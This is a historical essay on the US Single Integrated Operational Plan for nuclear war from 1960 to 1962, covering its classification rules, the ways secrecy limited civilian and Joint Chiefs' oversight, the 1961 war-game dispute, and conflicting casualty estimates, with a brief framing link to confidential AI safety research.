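# How Secrecy Kept US Nuclear War Plans from Review, and What It Suggests for Confidential AI Safety Work

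## The nuclear war plan and the rules that kept it secret

The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, was the United States' plan for strategic nuclear war from 1961 until 2003. It assigned a target and a strike time to every bomber and missile committed to it, and a route to each bomber. The military numbered the early versions by fiscal year, so SIOP-62, the first, was the plan for fiscal 1962. Every version was among the government's most closely held secrets. William Burr, in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007), noted that the government had never declassified one. Outsiders know the early plans from briefings, memoranda and official histories, which the Pentagon released in pieces, often decades later.

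### Why a single plan, and who wrote it

Before 1960 the United States had several nuclear war plans. NSC 30, a policy paper from the late 1940s, reserved the decision to use atomic weapons for the president. But according to a U.S. Navy history, it left the military free to plan for their use as it judged best. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, issued guidance in the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan (JSCP), and each commander used it to draw up a separate war plan.

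By the late 1950s too many commanders had the weapons for this to work well. Fighter-bombers could now carry megaton bombs, and the stockpile had grown. A March 1960 analysis found that Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command that held most of the long-range nuclear forces, was due to strike only about half of the firmly scheduled targets. Commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific were due to strike the rest, and two or more of them often wanted the same target. These figures come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for President Kennedy on September 13, 1961. To stop the forces from duplicating one another's strikes or flying into one another's explosions, the Joint Chiefs had tried worldwide conferences and coordination centers in England and Hawaii, but neither was enough.

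Polaris, the Navy's new submarine-launched missile, made the matter urgent. In mid-1959, a study of how to use it drew in Thomas Gates, Eisenhower's last Secretary of Defense. That August, General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent his colleagues about eighteen questions, including whether the country needed one integrated plan, which agency should write it, and which should review it.

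Gates settled on answers a year later, in a draft decision that he sent to the White House (*Letter From Gates to Goodpaster*). He concluded that the Joint Chiefs' own staff was not organized, manned or equipped to maintain a national target list, and that SAC's commander could do it. The commander would take a second title, Director of Strategic Target Planning, and would write the list and the plan as the Joint Chiefs' agent, with officers from every service. He would resolve disagreements between commands and point them out when he submitted the plan to the Joint Chiefs for approval.

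Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, took his objections to Eisenhower in person. The State Department has published his account of the two-hour meeting as *Draft Memorandum for the Record*. Burke was angry when he gave it, and his service's interests were at stake. He accepted that there should be one plan, but he expected SAC to produce a very different target list from the Joint Staff's, and he thought the Joint Chiefs would lose their influence over the drafting. Eisenhower regarded the dispute as procedural, because the Joint Chiefs could check the plan whoever wrote it. Burke answered that an organization unable to write the plan would have great difficulty checking it, especially in a hurry. Eisenhower let SAC prepare a first version and put off a permanent decision until the services had analyzed it.

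General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, assembled the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff at SAC headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska. It had 269 members in September 1960 and 302 by January 1961, after which Power cut it to 186. The Air Force held 129 of those 186 posts, according to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). The staff had about four months to produce SIOP-62 and relied on what SAC already had. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, visited in November 1960 and reported in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that the new plan refined, combined and expanded earlier SAC plans in its choice of targets and its damage standards. He did not consider it a new approach, but he recommended putting it into effect. Gates and the Joint Chiefs approved it on December 2, 1960. It took effect on April 15, 1961, according to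 the Joint Chiefs, or on April 1, according to SAC.

### From the president's guidance to the timing sheet

A pilot's orders under the SIOP were at the bottom of a long chain of documents. At the top was a secret study, No. 2009, which compared three ways of retaliating against the Soviet Union and its allies: striking military targets, cities and industry, or a mixture. The study favored the mixture, which it called the "optimum mix." On February 12, 1960, Eisenhower approved that concept and a minimum assurance of delivery of 75 percent, which is the planned probability that at least one weapon reaches the point of release against a target. This is the only presidential decision on targeting that the Joint Chiefs cited in their briefing to Kennedy.

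The JSCP remained the commanders' general guidance. For the SIOP, the Joint Chiefs added a narrower document in August 1960, the National Strategic Targeting and Attack Policy. Its two objectives were to destroy or neutralize the communist bloc's nuclear forces and its main military and government controls, and to attack its major urban and industrial centers. Gates's draft had called for enough damage to the cities to paralyze the economy. The version the Joint Chiefs described to Kennedy called for the general level of destruction given in Study 2009. The required destruction was therefore defined in a secret study, and Gates's draft orders gave Power only selected portions of it, on a strict need-to-know basis.

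To make the target list under this policy, the SIOP-62 planners started with the Bombing Encyclopedia, a catalog of more than 80,000 potential targets, and narrowed it to 3,729 installations that they judged essential to attack. Many of these were so close together that one explosion could destroy several, so the planners chose 1,060 aim points, or "desired ground zeros," to cover all 3,729.

SAC's history of the next plan, SIOP-63, describes the work in more detail. Analysts first gave each installation a value. A computer then grouped neighboring installations into "target islands" and looked for the smallest number of aim points that would meet the damage rules. The arithmetic of those rules strongly affected how many weapons the plan used. The analysts tentatively assigned a weapon to each aim point and examined its effects, including fallout on friendly countries.

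Other planners then assigned forces to aim points one sortie (a single flight by one aircraft or missile) at a time. They took an aim point from a priority list, studied the defenses around it and sketched a route. They then applied "degrading factors," such as mechanical failure, bad weather and enemy fire, which lowered the estimated chance of arrival. If the chance was too low, they tried to improve the flight, and if they couldn't, they tried a different sortie. The results went out on machine-processed cards to the commands that owned the aircraft, which planned each flight in detail from takeoff to a landing base after the strike. The commands returned their data to Omaha, where a computer searched it for conflicts, in which one weapon would go off while another crew was too near. After the staff resolved these, the computer printed a strike timing sheet for each sortie. Burr concluded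 from the histories that the SIOP essentially consisted of these sheets.

### The size of SIOP-62

Kennedy's briefers told him that 1,004 bombers and missiles were ready for immediate launch with 1,685 weapons. After a surprise attack with fifteen minutes' warning, these would be essentially all the United States had to retaliate with. With six hours to prepare, crews could ready 1,658 bombers and missiles, and with fourteen hours or more they could launch the full force of 2,244 from 112 bases, carrying 3,267 weapons. About 800 of the aim points were military, though many of those were in or near cities. A president could order the plan in retaliation or as a preemptive strike. He could also withhold attacks on some countries, but the Joint Chiefs warned that they had designed the plan "for execution as a whole" and that carrying out only part of it involved grave risks.

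Other declassified papers give slightly different figures. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, published one set from planning documents dated 1959 to 1961. Burr drew another from SAC's history of SIOP-62. A third is in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum that White House aide Carl Kaysen sent to Kennedy's military representative a week before the briefing.

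| Source | Aim points | Alert force | Full force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | 1,060 | 1,004 bombers and missiles, 1,685 weapons | 2,244 bombers and missiles, 3,267 weapons |
| National Security Archive | 1,060 (725 for the alert force) | 1,706 weapons | over 3,200 weapons |
| Burr | 1,043, of which 706 in the Soviet Union | not given | not given |
| *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* | not given | nearly 900 bombers and missiles, almost 1,500 weapons | some 2,300 bombers and missiles, about 3,400 weapons |

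The sources also disagree on how many launch options the plan had (14 or 16) and on how long the whole force needed to get ready (14 hours or 28). Some of the differences are probably due to the counts being made at different times, since the staff amended the plan throughout its life as units joined and left the force. The totals for the full force are within about 6 percent of one another. The Kennedy briefing's figures of 1,060 aim points and 3,267 weapons are a reasonable standard set if treated as approximate.

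### Classification, need-to-know and ESI

The general rules of secrecy in 1960 came from the White House's *Executive Order 10501*, issued in 1953. It allowed three levels, which differed in the harm that a leak could do:

- Confidential, for information whose disclosure could be "prejudicial" to the nation's defense interests.
- Secret, where disclosure could cause "serious damage," for example by compromising important military plans.
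- Top Secret, where it could cause "exceptionally grave damage," such as an armed attack on the country, a war or the compromise of defense plans.

A nuclear war plan clearly fits the last definition. The order also told officials to avoid overclassification "scrupulously," but its only test for choosing a level was the harm that disclosure could cause. Officials did not have to consider whether the information was correct or whether anyone independent had checked it.

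To read classified information under the 1953 order, a person needed both a clearance, which is an official finding of trustworthiness, and official duties that required the information. The second condition, called need-to-know, still applies. The Department of Defense manual *DoD Information Security Program* (2012, last amended in January 2025) requires a reader to have a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know. An officer with a Top Secret clearance may therefore have no right to see most Top Secret documents. The 1953 order also let department heads decide whether classified material could leave the executive branch, even when the outside person or agency asking for it had helped to produce it.

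Some information has a further restriction, usually called special access, which limits it to a list of approved readers for one subject and has its own entry rules. Under the current manual, people in special access programs sign an additional agreement and consent to random polygraph tests. The SIOP had its own category, Extremely Sensitive Information (ESI), which was in use by 1962. ESI was added to a page's ordinary classification level rather than being a fourth level, so a page could be Secret and ESI, and a reader needed approval for both.

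The fullest public statement of the entry rules came later and covers only contractors' employees. Under the Department of Defense's *Application of Special Eligibility and Clearance Requirements in the SIOP-ESI Program* (1978), an applicant needed a final Top Secret clearance and a special background investigation, and both the applicant and any spouse had to be US citizens. Officials were to deny access if they had any reasonable doubt. Requests went to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who alone could make exceptions to the basic requirements. The head of the body that approved the plan therefore also controlled which contractor employees could read its most sensitive parts. The SIOP-ESI category outlasted the SIOP and, in its present form, covers nuclear command and control. The U.S. Navy's *Safeguarding Nuclear Command and Control Extremely Sensitive Information* (2023) also applies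 to old SIOP material.

### What an enemy could have done with the plan

There were good reasons to keep SIOP-62 secret, and most came from its design. The plan sent bombers into Soviet airspace along corridors. The first weapons would hit the defenses at the edge, and later aircraft would bomb their way inward. An air defense commander who knew where the corridors began could have massed fighters there. Losses in one wave would also have led to losses in the next, because each wave relied on the one before it to clear the way.

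The timing of the attack was just as sensitive. Under the ground rules that Blouin and Ingelido (1960) circulated for the Joint Chiefs in *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS*, planners timed every launch and arrival from one common execution hour. They also had to leave enough time or distance between weapons that no crew would fly into the flash and radiation of another's bomb. Anyone with the timing sheets could have used the first few explosions to work out roughly when each later aircraft was due.

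The plan also recorded the force's weak points. Aircraft that could not operate in all weather made up 22 percent of the SIOP-62 force and carried 16 percent of its weapons, so an attacker who knew that figure had a reason to strike on a cloudy night. The preparation tables showed how much of the force a surprise attack might catch on the ground. Soviet officials with a list of 3,729 installations would have learned which sites American intelligence had found and which it had missed. They could then have moved whatever was movable and put new sites where American intelligence wasn't looking.

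The planners also could not have changed the routes quickly after a leak. SIOP-62 took four months to write and SIOP-63 took eight, so stolen routes might have stayed in force for much of a year.

The ESI label seems to have followed this reasoning. In 1962 Blouin and Ingelido circulated *General Format for SIOP-63*, an annex-by-annex outline of the coming plan. Only two entries carry the ESI mark, one for the penetration corridors and entry points and one for the positions of aircraft and missiles that would support the jamming of enemy radar. The entries for the target list and the expected damage are unmarked, although the outline does not show how the staff marked the finished pages. SAC's historians wrote a Top Secret account of how the staff built SIOP-63, including its quarrels over damage rules and reliability figures, and did not mark any of it ESI.

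The secrecy that hid the war plan from Soviet air defense also hid it from many of the officials, legislators and scientists who might have found mistakes in it. The question is whether the plan's faults lasted because of that secrecy or would have lasted anyway, and what the answer implies for people who now handle dangerous information, including safety researchers at AI laboratories and think tanks.

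## Secrecy from an enemy and secrecy from one's own overseers

Secrecy from an enemy keeps information from people who would use it to attack a country or blunt its attack. For the SIOP, that enemy was chiefly the Soviet Union. Secrecy from overseers keeps information from people whose job is to approve, fund, check or correct what the holders of the secret are doing. The SIOP's overseers were the president, the Secretary of Defense and his civilian staff, Congress (which did not see the plan) and the Joint Chiefs, who had to approve the plan written by the staff in Omaha.

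A single rule can keep a document from both enemies and overseers, because a secrecy rule specifies who may read something and excludes everyone else. Need-to-know excluded a Soviet air defense commander, but it also excluded a Pentagon budget analyst unless the official who controlled the document agreed that the analyst's duties required it. An officer thinking only of Soviet spies will want as few readers as possible, and will unintentionally leave few people able to find a plan's mistakes. Documents therefore tend to show whom a restriction kept out, and much less often why someone imposed it.

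To separate the two kinds of secrecy, it helps to ask what an enemy and an overseer could each have done with a piece of information. A map of the bombers' entry corridors would have been extremely useful to Soviet air defense, but a president could judge the plan without it. To decide whether he would ever use the plan, a president needed an estimate of how many people it would kill, which would not have helped anyone shoot down a bomber. The hard cases are facts that both an enemy and an overseer could use, such as the force's weak points.

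Between 1958 and 1962 the holders of the war plans withheld information in at least five ways, often several at once:

- Existence: outsiders don't know that a document exists, so they can't ask for it.
- Content: outsiders know about the document but can't read it, or can't read parts of it.
- Custody: a reader may look at the document but not keep it.
- Form: a reader gets a summary, usually a spoken one, instead of the document.
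- Analysis: a reader may have the document but may not test it, or may not bring in the people who could.

### Existence

The most serious claim is that the Joint Chiefs hid the existence of the war plan from the civilians above them. It comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1959 joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, and in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The New York Review of Books described the claim in a review of his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*. Before the SIOP, the plan for general nuclear war was in Annex C of the JSCP. The Joint Chiefs ordered that nobody show it to the Secretary of Defense or his civilian staff, or even tell them the document's name. When Kennedy's appointees arrived in January 1961, none of them had heard of the JSCP, Annex C or the SIOP.

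The review attributes this to rivalry between the services, the plan's technical complexity, and General Curtis LeMay, who wanted to choose the targets and the time of attack without interference. The explanation involving LeMay needs some caution because the review treats him as the main author of the 1960 plan, but General Power commanded SAC by then and directed the work.

Ellsberg was in a good position to know. In 1959 he joined a Navy-sponsored team that studied nuclear command in the Pacific, and the admiral in charge there let its members "talk to anyone, see anything." According to *Nuclear War Planning & Study of Crises*, a page on his website, his knowledge of the war plans was almost unique for a civilian. That means hardly any other civilian could confirm what he wrote. He also relied on officers to tell him what other people knew, and they sometimes misled him. For example,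 Air Force planners had convinced him that nobody had ever calculated how many people the plan would kill, but the Joint Chiefs promptly supplied a figure when the White House asked.

The order to conceal the JSCP, and the detail that it covered even the name, rest on his memoir alone. Other evidence limits how much could still have been concealed by the end of 1960. Gates ordered the SIOP, attended a formal presentation of it and approved it. At that presentation the Atlantic commander objected to how the planners had allowed for darkness and bad weather, so Gates heard at least one technical objection. On January 20, 1961, the day he left office, he wrote to the Joint Chiefs urging them to keep refining the plan. In March, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, told the Joint Chiefs to review the target planning staff's organization and methods, which he could hardly have done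 without having heard of the plan. Strategic Air Command recorded these events in its history of SIOP-63.

The review also describes the president and the Secretary of Defense as "out of the loop for fifteen years." This is too strong, and Ellsberg's own earlier account contradicts it. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) wrote that Eisenhower had approved the plans, including a single target list for every way a war might start.

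A narrower version of the claim is still plausible. Gates's approval of the SIOP in December 1960 doesn't show what his civilian staff or his predecessors knew about Annex C in 1958. NSC 30 had left the planning to the military, so a Secretary of Defense had no regular occasion to ask for the annex. The change of administration then removed most of the civilians who had learned about the SIOP, and someone had to brief the new ones. Ellsberg, then a 29-year-old analyst on loan from RAND, says he did some of this himself. In January 1961 he briefed McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, at a meeting arranged by Paul Nitze of the Defense Department. He told Bundy that American preparations centered on striking first, and that Eisenhower had approved attacks on cities as well as military sites however the war began. He also reported that Eisenhower had secretly authorized theater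 commanders to launch nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington. Bundy may also have heard these things from other people.

The ignorance did not last long. By September 5, 1961, Kaysen could name SIOP-62 in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* and argue that its two basic concepts might not suit the Berlin crisis. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, sent the memorandum to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs for comment the next day.

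It matters which outsider an order to hide the JSCP's name would have guarded against, because hiding the existence of something can be a sound precaution against an enemy. Code words covered the spy planes and satellites that photographed Soviet missile sites, and people without the right clearance were not supposed to know that the clearance existed. If Soviet officials had learned how much those cameras could capture, they could have hidden more. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, whose staff wrote Study 2009, was almost as obscure. According to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs*, its name reached the press only once, when a deputy director died in a plane crash in 1956. But Eisenhower knew all about the subcommittee and considered its studies essential, so its secrecy kept out the public and foreign governments without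 weakening his oversight.

If Ellsberg's account is right, hiding the name of the JSCP was secrecy from an overseer, and it is the hardest to defend of the five ways of withholding. Soviet leaders surely assumed that the United States had a plan for nuclear war, and they would have learned almost nothing from its title. Once the contents were safe, hiding the title from the Secretary of Defense added very little protection against Moscow, but it would have stopped him from asking to see the plan.

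### Content

ESI is the best example of secrecy aimed at an enemy, because in the outline of SIOP-63 it marked only details that Soviet air defense would have wanted. A standing instruction kept ESI out of SAC's history of that plan, but the history still describes the criticisms of the first plan by Kistiakowsky, the Army and the Navy, which could be explained without revealing any routes. In principle, then, the government could have kept the routes secret and still let a fairly large group of cleared people argue about whether the plan was any good.

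The history was itself Top Secret because its sources were. It went only to people with a need to know, and nobody could reproduce any of it without permission from the target planning staff. The staff could therefore block wider circulation of the best written account of the objections to its work.

The Pentagon's later withholding is also informative. The National Security Archive began asking for the SIOP histories in the 1990s and received copies without the most important passages. An appeal led to the release of much more in 2007. Two years later an interagency panel ordered the release of further details, including that fallout from SIOP-62 would have exceeded the Joint Chiefs' own limits, but it still withheld the total number of aim points in SIOP-63. Burr called this puzzling, because the total combined several countries and was nearly fifty years old.

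The fallout finding would not have helped a Soviet fighter pilot in 1961 either. It might have caused trouble with friendly and neutral countries on the edge of the communist bloc, which the limits were meant to protect. Their governments fit neither category well, because they were not enemies and had no formal say over the plan, although their people would have been exposed to the fallout.

A plan's content can be protected without hiding its name. GlobalSpec, a commercial catalog of technical standards, lists a 1998 instruction on safeguarding the SIOP whose title is marked unclassified.

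### Custody

On September 14, 1962, officers from the Joint Staff briefed Kennedy on SIOP-63. Eight days later General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent him a book of the briefing materials and suggested keeping it in the Joint Chiefs' war room when Kennedy was not using it. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode reports that Lemnitzer wanted it there because the staff could update it as the plan changed and because its contents were extremely sensitive. He added that a messenger could get it to the White House within minutes. The note does not record Kennedy's reply, and nobody has found the book.

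Both reasons were sensible. An out-of-date war plan in a president's desk could be dangerous in a crisis, and storing a copy there would give spies another place to look. But the arrangement would also have made it harder for Kennedy to oversee the plan. He would have had to ask the Joint Chiefs each time he wanted to check something, and he couldn't easily have lent the book to a skeptical aide for a weekend. If the staff replaced old pages with new ones, he would have had no earlier version to compare them with. Lemnitzer may not have wanted any of this, and he didn't conceal the plan. He made a suggestion that the president was free to refuse.

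He was treating other White House officials similarly. Two days earlier, Lemnitzer had sent Bundy the scripts of some briefings that Bundy had asked to read again (Lemnitzer, 1962, *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas*). An officer carried them over and remained on call to take them back to the Joint Staff. The scripts contained information that would be useful to both an enemy and an overseer. They listed how many nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe were on alert, and reported that only seven of the roughly 23 allied divisions due to be ready in central Europe on the first day of a war rated as good or excellent. A Soviet planner would have wanted that figure. Bundy needed it too, because the administration was trying to depend less on nuclear weapons in Europe, and weak conventional forces made that harder.

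The president received answers to his direct questions under similar controls. Kennedy asked about SIOP targets in Poland at a meeting on January 16, 1962. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for General Clifton* (1962) shows that Lemnitzer sent the answer four days later by special messenger, through the president's military aide.

One restriction on Kennedy's own papers is harder to assess. His naval aide wrote on August 1, 1962, that the president's emergency briefcase lacked certain information because Lemnitzer had told Kennedy that the president could not carry out the SIOP without consulting the Defense Department. Censors have deleted the words identifying that information. Lemnitzer's argument was about who took part in a launch decision, and he does not seem to have mentioned spies.

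These controls were looser in practice than the rules required. Only the addressee was supposed to read a document marked "Eyes Only." Ellsberg recalled that secretaries and assistants usually saw such papers too, and that he often read ones addressed to neither him nor his boss. A White House aide showed him one meant for the president alone.

### Form

Kennedy learned about the SIOP from briefings, and to some extent he had to. The plan's basic documents were timing sheets for individual flights, and SIOP-63 committed 1,712 aircraft as well as its missiles. No president could have read all of that, and most of it would not have helped him judge whether the plan made sense. But the people who write a briefing choose what goes in it, and the listener can't tell what they left out unless he, or someone working for him, can see the underlying material.

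McNamara's review of SIOP-63 is the clearest case. The Joint Chiefs received advance copies of the plan, finished two days of briefings on it near Omaha on June 19, 1962, and approved it. The next day McNamara heard the plan presented "in part," according to SAC's historians, who did not explain what the presenters omitted. His aides Fred Payne and Alain Enthoven had already advised him that he did not need to reject it, since the planners had followed their guidance, and that he could put any changes he wanted into the regular updates.

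On July 13 the Secretary of Defense confirmed in writing what he had asked Power for at the briefing. For each attack option, he wanted the number of weapons and their total explosive power, the expected damage, the Soviet forces likely to survive, and the casualty rates. He set a deadline of October 1 but let SIOP-63 take effect on August 1, two months before the figures were due.

Secrecy from the Soviet Union explains little of this, because McNamara was entitled to the figures and nobody seems to have refused him. Haste and habit explain more. The planners had worked long hours to finish the plan, and McNamara's aides had told him he could fix problems later. The Joint Chiefs also depended on summaries for much of the year. The Omaha planners had found briefing a burden during the first plan, so for SIOP-63 a liaison group under Brigadier General W. R. Peers took over the status briefings.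 Peers also gave the Joint Chiefs the group's considered opinion that the plan met their guidance. The group was probably right, but its job was to keep the planners and the Joint Chiefs in touch, and it had little reason to look for faults.

### Analysis

The last way of withholding a plan is to limit what people may do with it after they have it. The main case is a dispute over war games in August 1961. SAC's historians described it in their account of SIOP-63, whose footnotes let readers follow the dispute almost day by day.

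A war game here is a simulation of a conflict under set rules, which analysts use to find the range of possible outcomes. The idea of gaming the plan predated SIOP-62. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the last two of Twining's eighteen questions in 1959 concerned operational analysis and war gaming. On December 5, 1960, three days after Gates approved SIOP-62, Power ordered his own staff to game it. He wanted to find out how effective the plan was, improve later plans and train the planners.

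The staff prepared two games. In the hand game, a team playing the United States and a team playing the Soviet Union would make decisions against each other while a control group enforced the rules. The computer game would run a mathematical model that included chance. The rules mattered because a weak Soviet side would make the plan look better than it was. A policy committee with members from the services and commands debated the rules, and Power decided whatever the committee could not settle. In April 1961, for instance, he ruled on how the Soviet team should deal with American missile submarines.

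The work was well along when the Navy sent over the results of its own war game, the "Report of Simulation Investigation SIOP-62," in early August. The Navy had already been criticizing the plan for months. In June, the Atlantic and Pacific commanders' representatives in Omaha had complained that Power's methods for the next plan would repeat the defects of the first. Strategic Air Command gave the title of the Navy's report but not its conclusions, which the command's historians thought mattered less than the report's effect on the other games.

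Power complained on August 7 that the Navy might have compromised the war plan. The Navy's game had included civilian organizations, which did not normally have access to information about American forces' strengths, weaknesses, and tactics, or about the devices that helped bombers get past Soviet defenses. The Navy answered two days later that it was confident nothing had leaked. Power stopped all his staff's hand games anyway and had the material destroyed. On August 12 he asked the Joint Chiefs to make other commands stop any game involving SAC forces.

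The Joint Chiefs gave him part of what he wanted. On August 30 they ruled that civilian contractors could no longer take part in war games of current plans, but they refused to stop commanders from evaluating the parts of a plan in which those commanders had a direct interest.

Power also objected that the Navy's assumptions were unrealistic and its conclusions therefore invalid. This was an ordinary technical criticism and may have been correct. The normal response would have been to list the bad assumptions, change them and run the game again. But the comments he received from the Air Force's representative on his staff date from August 30, and he sent his own conclusions to the Joint Chiefs on September 7. By then he had shut down his hand games and the Joint Chiefs had barred the contractors. The security complaint had settled who could take part in the games before anyone at the top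 had the full technical case.

In November the Joint Chiefs issued a general policy that sorted war games into four categories. The first covered games of joint war plans on which national security depended. Only Power, as director of target planning, and the commanders of the unified and specified commands (the regional commands and SAC) could conduct these games. Their stated purposes included finding weaknesses in the plans and helping the Joint Chiefs review them. The head of the Navy was not one of those commanders, so on a plain reading of the policy, his staff could not have repeated its August game even without contractors. The Atlantic and Pacific commanders, both admirals, could still test their own parts of the plan.

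Power's complaint was reasonable as a way to protect secrets from the Soviet Union. Tactics and penetration devices were close to what the ESI label covered, and every contractor employee was one more person who could lose or sell a document. The Navy was not a neutral judge of whether its own game had been secure. If the contractors had no approval to see this material, Power was right to object.

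The destruction of his own staff's material is much harder to explain in this way. The people who had it had written the plan, so burning it took nothing away from an unauthorized reader. A cautious officer might still have wanted records of a hand game destroyed, because they would have set out American weaknesses next to the best Soviet replies. But if the plan was already compromised, the obvious remedy was to change the routes and tactics, and SAC's historians mention no such change in their account.

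Whatever Power intended, he had kept the results of the hand games from the Joint Chiefs, who were supposed to be reviewing his work. In November 1961 the Joint War Games Control Group, a new body that worked for the Joint Chiefs, asked for the SIOP-62 material for a study of what the United States and the communist bloc would have left after a nuclear exchange. The group was told that everything on both sides' plans had been destroyed.

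The computer game survived in a reduced form. Its results appeared in two technical memorandums in January 1962, which covered how many American bombers and missiles an enemy attack would destroy before launch. The analysts found that such attacks were the largest cause of losses before launch, and that putting more of the force on alert would increase the number of weapons delivered. These findings were useful to a commander who wanted more aircraft on alert, but they did not address the Navy's main complaint that the plan attacked too many targets with too much force.

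The ban on contractors did not exclude all civilians. In April 1962 the Joint Chiefs told Power to run a comprehensive war game of SIOP-63, so Power was again in charge of testing a plan he had written. But when McNamara asked that July for his tables, with estimates to come from war gaming, he named Enthoven, a civilian on his own staff, to represent him while the military developed the data.

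## What the casualty estimates counted

A small staff under the National Security Council began calculating death tolls from nuclear war for Eisenhower in the 1950s, and Kennedy's White House asked the Joint Chiefs for a death toll more than a year before McNamara requested casualty rates in July 1962. Published totals for the first SIOP range from a little over 200 million people to about 600 million, and they don't all count the same thing.

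A casualty estimate is a calculation of how many people an attack would kill or injure. Before doing any arithmetic, the analysts have to make several choices:

- Harm: "casualties" can mean the dead alone, or the dead and injured together.
- Place: analysts can count people only in the countries under attack, or also people downwind.
- Time: blast kills quickly, but fallout (radioactive dust from an explosion) can kill over weeks or months, so an early cutoff lowers the total.
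- Effects: blast and fallout are the usual ones, while fire, hunger and disease are harder to predict.
- Weapons: a count may cover one side's weapons or both sides', and it needs an assumption about how many arrive.
- Shelter: people under cover receive less radiation than people in the open.

A single one of these choices can change the result substantially. *Fatalities 1966 Targets 1967*, a later American estimate, assumed that about 80 percent of Americans and Soviets would have improvised protection from fallout. Without that protection, according to the estimate, casualties in the two countries would be 50 to 80 percent higher.

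### Ellsberg's question

Ellsberg drafted the White House's question in the spring of 1961, while on loan to McNamara's office, and he meant it as a trap. His Air Force colleagues had told him that no estimate of total deaths existed, and he believed them. He therefore expected the Joint Chiefs either to admit that they had no answer or to improvise one so low that he could discredit it. Either response would have helped McNamara change the war plans. Ellsberg later explained that he asked only about the Soviet Union and China so that the Joint Staff couldn't ask for more time to work out the deaths in Albania.

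Robert Komer, a national security aide at the White House, sent the question in Kennedy's name. The answer came about a week later, on a single sheet for the president's eyes only, and Komer showed it to Ellsberg. It was a graph of deaths against months since the attack. A straight line rose from 275 million deaths in the first hours to 325 million at six months, an arbitrary stopping point.

That same morning Ellsberg drafted a second question, asking how many people American weapons would kill in the rest of the world. A table with footnotes arrived about a week later. By his account, it added roughly 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe and, depending on the wind, perhaps another 100 million in Western Europe. At least 100 million more would die in mostly neutral countries near the communist bloc, including Finland, Austria, Afghanistan and India. Fallout from the attack on Leningrad's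 submarine pens would wipe out Finland. With the 325 million from the graph, the total is about 625 million, which Ellsberg gives as roughly 600 million.

No archive appears to have released the graph or the table, and the graph in Ellsberg's 2009 article is a redrawing. When Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, mentioned his figures in 2011, the only source it cited was one of his memoirs. Norris (2018) recounts in *Daniel Ellsberg's Essential Truths About Our Nuclear Age* that Ellsberg copied thousands of pages on nuclear planning along with the Pentagon Papers and meant to publish both, but the nuclear pages were lost.

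A 2004 Knight Ridder newspaper article, *Source of Pentagon Papers calls for more leaks*, has nearly the same question and the same starting figure of 275 million, so Ellsberg probably didn't embellish the number later. He could still have misread or misremembered the sheet.

### The Joint Chiefs' figures of June 1961

The best declassified figures are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Berlin Contingency Planning* (1961), which went to McNamara on June 26 and became public in 2011. It answered a different set of questions, asked by Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State who was advising Kennedy on the Berlin crisis. Acheson wanted to know how much of the Soviet nuclear force an American attack would destroy, and what a war would do to civilians in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union.

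The blog Unredacted announced the release under a headline that gave the expected dead as 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and 2.6 million Poles. The Soviet figure is a mistake. The original document gives only percentages for the Soviet Union and China, and it puts casualties from the full force at 54 percent of the Soviet population. The blog took that population to be 217 million, which would make the figure about 117 million. The writer may have accidentally used a rounded population of 200 million, 54 percent of which is 108 million.

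The 54 percent is probably not a misprint. The Joint Chiefs expected the full force to cause casualties among 71 percent of the Soviet urban population and 39 percent of the rural population. Those rates average 54 percent if about 47 percent of the population was urban, and the separate percentages for the alert force imply the same urban share. The Chinese figure is also sound, since it is 16 percent of an estimated 650 million people. The Polish figure, 2,636,000, appears in the original as a number.

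A more serious problem is that the Joint Chiefs did not say whether "casualties" meant only deaths. The blog assumed it did, and so did Kaysen, who told the White House in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* that the full force would be expected to kill 54 percent of the Soviet population. His reading is probably right, because he was working from the same figures within weeks of their appearance and could have asked what they meant. If the count includes the injured, the Joint Chiefs expected fewer than 117 million Soviet deaths.

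The Joint Chiefs did explain most of their other choices. They assumed that at least one weapon would arrive at every aim point. They counted fallout for the first 72 hours only, with a 60 percent allowance for shielding. They left out forces that regional commanders held outside the SIOP. They also assumed that the enemy would destroy no American bombers or missiles before launch, but conceded that this would probably be somewhat inaccurate in any real war.

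### Why the two sets of figures differ

For the Soviet Union and China together, the June percentages come to about 221 million casualties. Ellsberg's graph started 54 million higher and ended 104 million higher.

The different cutoffs can explain much of the second gap. In a study that Eisenhower saw in 1958, deaths in the communist bloc nearly tripled between the day of the attack and the thirtieth day, so a count that stopped after three days could have missed a great many deaths. Kaysen thought the June figures were too low partly for this reason. But the cutoff can't explain the first gap, because Ellsberg's line began at 275 million within hours of the attack, when the toll should have been lower than after three days.

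If Ellsberg's number is right, the two estimates must have differed in at least one other choice. He asked about the general war plans as a whole, so his number could have included the theater forces that the June figures excluded. The two estimates may also have assumed different amounts of shelter.

The estimates may also have counted different numbers of explosions. According to *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, the planners gave the average SIOP weapon a 56.8 percent chance of delivery. They would therefore have expected about 1,940 of the 3,423 weapons to reach the 1,077 aim points. If the June analysts counted only one explosion at each aim point, they left out more than 40 percent of the expected explosions, along with their fallout. Any of these differences could explain the gap of 54 million people, but no released document shows which one did.

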